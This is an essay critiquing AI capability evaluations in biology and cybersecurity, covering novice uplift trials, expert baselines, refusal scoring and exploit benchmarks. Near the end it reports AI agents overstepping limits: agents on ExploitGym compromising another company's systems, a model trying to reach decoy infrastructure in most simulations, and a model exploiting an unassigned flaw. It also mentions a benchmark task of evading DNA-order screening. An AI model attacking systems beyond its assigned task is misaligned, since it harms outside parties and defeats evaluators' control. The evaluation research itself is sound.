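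Experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. In a real laboratory, they would often have days, and many would ask a colleague early on.

Experts often answer only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, a single expert outperformed GPT-5.5, but that expert had answered only two questions. Someone who answers 40% of such questions correctly would get two out of two right 16% of the time.

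Low expert scores also make it hard to find errors in the answer key. If virologists disagree with the key on 78% of questions, their disagreement can't distinguish hard questions from those where the key is wrong. The models' scores provide some reassurance. Random guessing matches the key 1 time in 16 on a question with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 on one with ten, so if a model matches it half the time, many of the key's answers are probably correct. But a model could also share a mistaken belief with the people who wrote the key.

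OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem with Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. Nobody can look up the results, and answers are scored against what happened in the laboratory. With only 21 results, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

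### Giving the questions to novices

Zhang and colleagues tested how much models help non-biologists, using eight sets of tasks and two groups of participants. Over two months, ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered questions from six tests: the virology test, two similar SecureBio tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, and worked on longer computer-based tasks. Each was in either the control arm or the assisted arm.

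Participants in the assisted arm could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before, so they may have got more help from the models than a typical novice would.

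Assisted participants did better on seven of the eight sets. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate than the control arm, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% in the control arm and just over 17% in the assisted arm, roughly 3.4 times as high.

The results varied widely between tests. The ratios and odds ratios in the table are calculated from the scores in the paper. Fragment design is a programming task from ABC-Bench.

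| Test | Control arm | Assisted arm | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |

The models raised scores by more percentage points on human pathogens than on virology, but the odds ratio was slightly higher on virology. If the virology control arm had scored 10.4%, the same odds ratio would have produced a gain of about 35 points. The gain on virology may therefore be smaller because the questions were harder, not because the models' help was less useful.

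The fragment design result comes from only 15 people. Its scores are consistent with one success among six control participants and seven among nine assisted ones, so the odds ratio is very uncertain. On another ABC-Bench task, the control and assisted groups both scored zero, so the task was too hard to show whether the models helped.

On the three tests with several correct statements per question, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer would need to match the key. The assisted arm did better at every checkpoint by this measure too, so strict scoring doesn't explain the uplift.

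### Did assisted novices beat experts?

Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including virology (27.7% to 22.2%) and human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%). Experts scored higher on molecular biology (32.5% to 25.3%).

These leads are much less certain than the uplift. Two participants worked on each of the 60 virology questions, so the assisted score is based on at most 120 answers. Its margin of error is at least 8 points, which is larger than the 5.5-point lead over experts. On human pathogens, the lead is 10.3 points and the margin is at least 11. The real margins are wider because the same ten people supplied all these answers. The uplift on virology is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only 60 answers per arm.

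The time limits also favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each virology question, three to six times as long as the experts. The extra time seems to have done little for novices without AI, whose scores hardly changed as they worked. But a virologist would probably gain more than a novice from another hour with research papers.

The study gives good evidence that models help novices answer these questions, and fairly weak evidence that the novices became better than experts. The first result matters more for most risk claims, because an attacker can succeed without outperforming a virologist.

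### The task without uplift

The exception was Long-Form Virology, a multi-part task on which the control arm scored 58.2% and the assisted arm 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both arms had received the published paper that the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from searching the literature to reading a paper.

If they are right, how evaluators select questions strongly affects the uplift they measure. The virology test favours questions that a search can't answer, which puts a control arm with only a search engine at a disadvantage. But one good paper is enough for some steps of an attack, and the uplift on virology questions may greatly overstate the benefit on those steps.

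The evidence for this explanation is limited. Long-Form Virology was a single task with 15 participants, all from the technical group, and it differed from the question tests in many other ways. The two arms did about equally well on the first part of the task, the assisted arm did better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth. A cleaner experiment would use the same questions and give the key paper to a random half of each arm.

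### When models do better alone

On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices assisted by models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. Novices would have done much better by copying the best model's answers, but they had no easy way to know which model was best. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

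The score a model gets on its own may therefore overestimate what its present users get from it, but it may be a fair guide to what a more trusting user would get on questions like these. An evaluator making a rule-out claim should look at both the model's score and its users' score and give more weight to the higher one, since an attacker could learn to use the models better than the participants did.

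Humanity's Last Exam seemed to show the opposite pattern. Assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. But there were only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, so the difference is between five correct answers and about four. Some participants had also found these questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early.

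All of these tests make part of the job easier by giving the novice a well-framed question. In a laboratory, the novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. The model's advice might still be wrong, as it often was in the laboratory trial analysed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Novices are also poor judges of such advice. Assisted participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

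The study's finding about safeguards needs similar caution. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of assisted participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They used a language model to label what participants wrote, and it also found signs of refusals for 22% of control participants, even though that group had no model to use. The virology questions also exclude overtly hazardous material, the kind safeguards are most likely to block.

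### When every model beats the experts

By late 2026, beating the experts no longer distinguished one strong model from another. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model Beam with 12 others that anyone can download. On the 100 human pathogen questions, all 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, far above the 31% Reflection AI uses as its expert reference. On the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the virology test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam 52% and experts 21.1%.

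The scores don't separate the best models either, since the top five on human pathogens were within one point of each other. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these five is about 0.98 even without their discount for large tests, although the best score is only 61%. Faulty questions may be holding the scores down, or the questions may require a lot of knowledge that none of the models has yet. The experts score 31%, so no human result shows how high a score is possible.

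Refusals also complicate comparisons by removing questions from a model's score. GPT-5.5 got 64.7% on SecureBio's human pathogen test. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. Suppose a model refuses 92 of 100 questions and gets six of the other eight right. It scores 75% if the evaluator ignores refusals and 6% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. The first score covers only the eight questions the model's safeguards let through, and the second mostly measures the safeguards. To compare knowledge, an evaluator could score every model on the questions they all answered, or test versions without safeguards.

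High scores on expert questions also don't guarantee that a novice can do anything useful with the model. Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific or technical education to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Both models answer about half of the virology questions correctly. After five hours, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero on a scale that experts helped design. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

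Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model and nearly everyone scored at the bottom of the scale. An average or median is also the wrong measure if one capable user is enough for an attack. The trial does show that a model can outscore experts on questions while most novices using it still can't produce a usable plan.

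### Whether relevance was judged or measured

In their August 2026 analysis for the research organisation RAND, Ellison and colleagues were less interested in comparing models with people than in what AI can do now that it couldn't before. Many biology tasks no longer help answer this, but the analysis identified a "discriminating frontier" of tasks that still do.

Discrimination here has a technical meaning. A common version of item response theory gives each item a second number, a, so that the chance of success becomes

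1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When a is high, the chance of success rises steeply around the item's difficulty, so the item separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. At a = 0, every model has the same chance of success, so the item provides no information about ability.

Hard items don't necessarily discriminate well. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted this formula to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The median a was 2.63 for computer science and AI but only 0.77 for engineering, and the hardest subjects didn't always separate models best. The information from an item is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so at p = 50% one item with a = 2.63 provides about as much information as 12 items with a = 0.77. An evaluator who keeps questions only because models fail them may therefore keep many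 that provide little information.

Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks behind most of the recent gains as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Item response theory estimates difficulty and discrimination from the models' answers, which contain no information about harm. The link to risk seems to have come from the other part of their method, an interpretive taxonomy that classifies tasks by what success on them might mean. This link is a judgement by specialists and may well be a good one, but the models' answers didn't test it.

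We should also expect gains to be somewhat concentrated in difficult questions, whatever their subject. In the simplest item response model, a one-unit rise in ability adds about 3 percentage points on questions that an AI model already answers correctly 95% of the time, but 24.5 points on those it answers correctly 38% of the time. If specialists tend to classify harder questions as more relevant to risk, general progress in biology will look like progress in the dangerous parts of it.

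An evaluator could separate general improvement in biology from improvement in the areas that worry specialists by comparing scores on questions of equal difficulty. Suppose one generation of models correctly answers 38% of both the risk-relevant questions and a matched set of other biology questions. If the next generation answers 62% of both correctly, the models have improved at biology in general. If it answers 75% of the risk-relevant set and 50% of the other, they have improved more in the areas that worry specialists.

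Even that wouldn't measure relevance, because specialists would still decide which questions belong in which set. Measuring it would require checking whether models that do better on the questions they chose as relevant also give novices more help with a practical task, and whether scores on the other questions predict that help just as well.

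## Biology trials: testing whether question scores predict laboratory performance

To find out whether hard questions predict risk, an evaluator needs an outcome outside the questions, such as whether a novice manages to grow living cells or produce a harmless virus. Adding more questions can't establish this. If models that do well on one set of virology questions also do well on another, both sets may measure useful knowledge, or both may measure skill at answering exam questions.

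Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on hard questions but only 2 points higher on easy ones. If novices complete 10% of laboratory tasks with the old model and 20% with the new one, the hard-question scores predicted the increase better. The larger gain on hard questions was a false alarm if novices complete 10% with either model.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

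*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial with such an outcome. Righetti, a co-author, had proposed a similar trial in 2024. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

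The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control arm with internet access and 77 to an assisted arm that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. They had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial was therefore a fairly direct test of whether models that answer hard questions well also help novices in a laboratory.

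The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed a core series that imitates part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began. They registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which arm. They lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial but before learning the assignments, so the results by arm can't have guided the change.

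Five people in the control arm completed the core sequence (6.6%, 95% confidence interval 2.8% to 14.5%), compared with four in the assisted arm (5.2%, interval 2.0% to 12.6%). The success rates in the table follow from the counts, differences and ratios in the paper.

| Task | Control arm | Assisted arm | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
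| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The assisted arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

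Partial progress gives more evidence that the models helped. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks that came after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the assisted arm than of the unassisted arm reached the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further. These 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four.

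The researchers had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. For measuring RNA, 18.2% of the assisted arm reached it, compared with 9.2% of the control arm. For producing a virus, the rates were almost equal at about 13%. More assisted participants succeeded at that task than reached its milestone, which was possible because the milestone and the success criterion measured different things. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a step is easier than the final one because experts call it intermediate.

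### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the assisted arm to complete the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the control arm did, and completion rates in both arms were close to zero. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to 17.4%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

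The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, far below the 21.6 points the researchers planned for. On written and computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.16. The same odds ratio in the laboratory would have raised completion of the core sequence to about 23%. The trial's counts give an odds ratio of 0.78, with an approximate interval of 0.2 to 3.0. That interval overlaps only slightly with the 2.63 to 6.87 interval from the computer-based tasks, so the uplift probably didn't carry over fully to the laboratory.

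The success rate for growing cells was well above the floor, and this task supports the same conclusion. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the success rate from 55% to 84%, but the assisted arm reached only 69%. The observed odds ratio was about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5. Task difficulty can explain why the main result was so uncertain, but it probably can't explain the whole gap between question scores and laboratory performance.

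In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate seems the best summary of the trial. It suggests that the models probably helped modestly but may not have helped at all, and that an average effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for those models and users. A few unusually capable users could still have gained more than the average.

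The trial doesn't show how likely a novice is to complete an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also kept the tasks separate, so no participant had to turn the results of one into the starting material for the next.

### Written plans and the choice of measure

Laboratory trials are slow, so developers more often ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. One threshold was a fivefold improvement over the control group. In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg noted that the control group had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach that threshold.

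Whether a fivefold threshold is reachable depends on how difficult the test is. If harder grading had reduced the control score to 10%, the threshold would have been 50%. If easier grading had raised it to 50%, a perfect plan would only have doubled the control score. Other measures of improvement avoid impossible thresholds but set very different standards. Starting from 25%, multiplying the odds by five gives 62.5%, while dividing the missing marks by five gives 85%. A developer should check that its threshold is reachable at the control score it expects, and preferably run a small pilot first.

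Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable.

The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. In an earlier trial, users of the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With groups this small, a difference of about one failure is weak evidence that one model is more helpful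 than another.

A count of critical failures measures risk more directly than a percentage score does, but the average count can still mislead. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, people averaging 6.6 failures would write a flawless protocol 0.03% of the time, and people averaging 4.3 would do so 0.7% of the time. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8, the rate would be 15%. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 removes a third of the mistakes but may therefore add almost no working protocols, while reducing it further to 1.8 could add many.

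Mythos Preview looked much more capable when judged by its question scores. It scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%, and 81% and 94% on two long virology design tasks, but even the best protocol written with its help contained two critical failures.

Anthropic took the trial as evidence that the model was getting better at combining published knowledge, and it applied its safeguards for known biological weapons. It also stressed that experts would find even a perfect protocol difficult to follow. The improvement supports precaution, but the trial isn't evidence that a novice could carry out the work.

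### Later trials without the same comparison

Anthropic's list of evaluations for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, doesn't include the virology protocol trial. The closest successor with a control group was a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a control group of three is too small to show how large it was.

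In biology, Anthropic put more weight on an exercise in which six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

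Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the other teams'. Anthropic concluded that the model largely makes up for a lack of specialist knowledge on this task.

That may be right, but every team in both exercises had the model. The specialists might have had little advantage without it, either because the task didn't need their knowledge or because the graders couldn't recognise its value. Even if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Adding specialist and generalist teams without the model would show whether specialists had an advantage to begin with.

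Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos 5 system card that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It also says it gives less weight to short exercises because models' real-world performance tends to lag behind their evaluation scores.

### Testing an agent's work in a laboratory

Evaluators can also test models without relying on question scores by running what the models produce. *ABC-Bench* gives AI agents three practical tasks: designing DNA fragments, evading the safety checks on DNA orders and writing code for a laboratory robot. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. They averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on evading the checks and 20% on programming the robot.

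Every model tested beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on fragment design, but it refused more than half of the attempts, and the benchmark corrects scores for refusals.

The expert scores reflect programming skill as well as knowledge of biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that all three tasks involved programming, where the experts fell furthest behind, and that the experts' motivation varied. They received $200 per task for up to five hours of work. SecureBio suggests that the task of evading the checks may be more relevant to risk, because it required creativity in biology and the experts were most competitive on it. This reasoning makes sense for comparing models with experts, but an attacker who can't program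 might gain a lot from a model that can.

To test whether success on the robot task carried over to a laboratory, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini-high to control a real robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA kit, photographs of the robot and the locations of the materials, and passed back any error messages. All three runs produced the right DNA.

The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. The researchers think this is because it didn't always check its code in the simulator, whereas the assistant kept returning error messages until the code ran. A computer-based score can therefore also underestimate practical performance when the real task gives useful feedback. But there were only three runs, and a method that works 40% of the time would succeed all three times about 6% of the time.

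These runs also started from a much easier point than DNA assembly in the novice trial, where participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents and do the work by hand. No one attempted the robot experiment without a model, so it measures what the model can do with an assistant, not uplift.

### Why good answers may not lead to laboratory success

The most familiar explanation for the gap is that novices lack hands-on skill. Participants in both arms of the novice trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory techniques better by watching than by reading. But participants succeeded much more often at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes hands-on skill, than at assembling DNA. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse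 needs only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity specialists may rely too much on attackers' inexperience.

Automation could weaken this barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, though people built this one, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The research on AutoDNA didn't measure how much the laboratory would help a novice.

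Users may also get less help from a model than it can give. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. In the laboratory trial, some assisted participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture to the OpenAI or Google models, although a photograph might have shown what was going wrong. However, participants who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimate was imprecise and participants who were struggling may have used the models more.

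For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. But human users added little on the virology protocol. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 in protocols biologists wrote with it, so the model's own mistakes were probably the main obstacle there.

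Wrong advice was also a problem in the novice trial, where the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Assisted participants ordered their first materials sooner than the control arm, but were about as likely to order the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, including on which DNA fragments to use. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a trial with current models could find considerably more uplift.

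Benchmark questions may hide such mistakes because their evidence is unusually clean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. It introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Scores on such tasks could predict how useful a model is in the laboratory better than scores on harder questions with tidier evidence, but this would also need to be checked against an outcome outside the test.

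Unlike explanations of what caused the gap, low statistical power concerns how well the trial measured it. Low power could account for much of the apparent lack of uplift on the core sequence, but less of the modest result on growing cells.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Repeating the trial with a newer model would show whether uplift has grown, but if it hadn't, the reason would still be unclear. Two more arms would help identify it. In one, participants would follow a correct protocol written by an expert. In the other, someone skilled at using language models but untrained in biology would put the novices' questions to the older model. The invented success rates below show the results to expect from each possible obstacle if it were the only one.

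| Arm | Hands-on skill | Poor use of the model | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Older model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Newer model | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Older model with a skilled user | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Expert's protocol | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Distinguishing 10% from 30% with 80% power takes about 60 people per arm, so this trial would need around 300 people, twice as many as the original. In practice the obstacles probably combine, which would shrink the differences and require even more people.

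Choosing tasks of moderate difficulty would reduce the number of people a trial needs. To detect a doubling of the odds of success, a trial needs about 400 people per arm if 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, but only about 140 if 55% succeeds. The moderate task would still have to be a necessary part of the attack.

Comparing two models still wouldn't show which questions predict laboratory uplift. If the newer model helped more, every test on which it scored higher would appear to have predicted the result, including tests unrelated to biology. An evaluator would need several models with different strengths, such as one that scored best on virology but not on basic laboratory questions.

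Comparing tasks within one trial would be cheaper than comparing separate trials. In the novice trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, and the assisted arm did better than the control arm on growing cells but not on assembling DNA. Two tasks could easily fit this pattern by chance. With 20 tasks, an evaluator could score the models' advice on each one beforehand and check whether novices gained most where the advice was best. Scoring the models on both easy and hard questions about each task would show which kind better predicts the novices' gains.

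## Cyber exploit tests: how the choice of vulnerabilities sets the score

Outcomes are easier to measure in cyber evaluations than in biological ones, because a model can attack real software in a closed environment and a program can check within hours whether the attack worked. But the score still depends on which vulnerabilities the model is given. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one selection and 42.4% on another.

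A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a program or input that misuses it. One of the most serious results of an exploit is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions they choose on the target. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and many cyber tests give the model a known flaw and measure only whether it can exploit it.

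### Tests that models have outgrown

In a capture-the-flag task, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench has 40 of these tasks from four competitions for professionals, and its developers chose them to cover a wide range of difficulty. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved all 35 of the tasks the company ran. It would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five, so Cybench can hardly distinguish between the strongest models any longer.

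CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program but not the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, but Epoch AI suspects in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that CyberGym is essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make it clear that the model must use the flaw described. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be cases where the model crashed the program using a different flaw.

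### Two selections of real flaws

Two newer tests require more than a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to Epoch AI, all of these flaws allow arbitrary code execution or very probably do. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 flaws and didn't filter them this way. It mainly required that each flaw could be reproduced, and many came from automated tools that record crashes whether or not an attacker could use them.

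OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that it thinks 60% to 70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities are exploitable with the usual settings. If so, Astra exploited between 61% (42.4/70) and 71% (42.4/60) of the exploitable ones, and the unexploitable ones account for 30 to 40 of the 57.6 percentage points it missed.

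The accuracy of this rescaling depends on the estimate, which nobody has checked flaw by flaw. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, so they can't confirm that every task is possible. Astra's score does show that at least 42% of the flaws are exploitable, provided its successes used the assigned flaws.

Unexploitable flaws also shrink the measured difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading cyber model, scored 30.3% on ExploitGym, 12.1 points behind Astra. If 65% of the flaws are exploitable, the gap on those flaws is 18.6 points. The ratio of the two scores stays at 1.4, but the odds ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.1.

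The tests differ in several other ways that affect the scores.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Software | V8 only | 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel |
| Standard defences | On | Off by default |
| Help given | Description of the flaw and its official fix | Description of the flaw and an input that triggers it |
| Scoring | 16 steps, with full marks for code execution | Pass or fail |
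| Attempts per flaw | Three in the original study, five in OpenAI's | One in the original study |
| Limit in the original study | 300 turns | Two hours |

Some of these differences make ExploitBench harder. It keeps the target software's standard defences on, so Astra's perfect score is more impressive than the same score on undefended software would be.

Allowing more attempts has the opposite effect. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the 100% score combines the model's results from five attempts at each flaw. A model with a 65% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than this, but they could still close much of the gap that remains after rescaling.

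The tests also treat the use of unassigned flaws differently. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different known one and achieved code execution with that. ExploitGym has an AI judge check that the model used the assigned flaw. In the original study, Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks, but only 157 counted as successes. The higher count may be a better measure of danger, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The stricter count is better for comparing how well models exploit a particular flaw.

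### Comparing the tests on the same software

The results for Mythos Preview allow a fairer comparison, because both studies ran it on V8 with defences on. It achieved code execution on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (44%), but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%).

Part of this difference comes from the number of attempts. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the flaws it exploited in ExploitBench. With one attempt at each flaw, it would have exploited about 12 of the 41, or 29%. The ExploitGym figure is also slightly too low, because Wang and colleagues turned the defences on only for tasks the model had already solved without them. A flaw therefore had to be exploited twice to count, and some second attempts would have failed by chance.

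All else being equal, unexploitable flaws could explain the remaining gap between 29% and 9% if about a third of ExploitGym's V8 flaws were exploitable with defences on. A third is plausible, since the estimate that 60% to 70% are exploitable applies with defences off. But ExploitBench also gave the model the official fix, which points to the faulty code, and set a different limit on its work. Selection is probably the largest cause of the gap, though we can't tell its share from these results. An evaluator could measure it by having specialists mark which ExploitGym flaws are exploitable, then running one model on those flaws and on ExploitBench under the same rules.

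### Partial credit and giving up

ExploitBench measures progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control. In Lee and Brumley's main setup, none of the eight publicly available models achieved code execution on any flaw, so a pass-or-fail score would have put all eight at zero. The steps show that GPT-5.5 could at least trigger 27 of the 41 flaws, while Claude Haiku 4.5 could trigger only 5.

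Partial credit can also make a model look closer to a successful attack than it is. The nine lowest steps don't take the model outside V8's own protections, so a model could score 56% by completing only those steps on every flaw. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, a repackaged version of the test, reports the rate of code execution separately from the average number of steps. The code execution rate matters more for a rule-in claim, while the average number of steps is better for spotting progress early.

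A low score can also mean that the model stopped trying. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, divided ExploitBench into 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview had achieved code execution and 20 on which it had not. (The 21 probably include successes from outside Lee and Brumley's main setup.) They ran two other models, a DeepSeek model and MiMo. More than 90% of the runs ended because the model gave up before using up its allowance.

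When the researchers instead made the DeepSeek model continue, it completed 2.4 more of the 16 steps on the 21 easier flaws and 1.2 more on the 20 harder ones. An evaluator who kept only the flaws Mythos Preview had failed on would have measured half as much benefit from continuing as on the easier ones. Both figures compare separate runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. If 30% to 40% of the flaws really are unexploitable, some of those judgements were correct, but the score counts them as failures. To measure whether a model can recognise an unexploitable flaw, an evaluator would need to label those flaws and score them separately.

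Impossible tasks can also lead a model to attack something else. Agents running ExploitGym once compromised another company's systems, an event known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later simulation built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An evaluator who selects the hardest tasks therefore needs strong isolation and should read the transcripts before treating a success as evidence of skill at the assigned task.

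### A rebuilt test with recent flaws

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model may have learned about them in training. Lee and Brumley's grader changes details of the target between runs, so an exploit copied with fixed values fails, and 429 submissions with fixed values earned no credit for them. Models can still remember a general approach, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. They also published their code and the transcripts of the public models, which later models may have seen.

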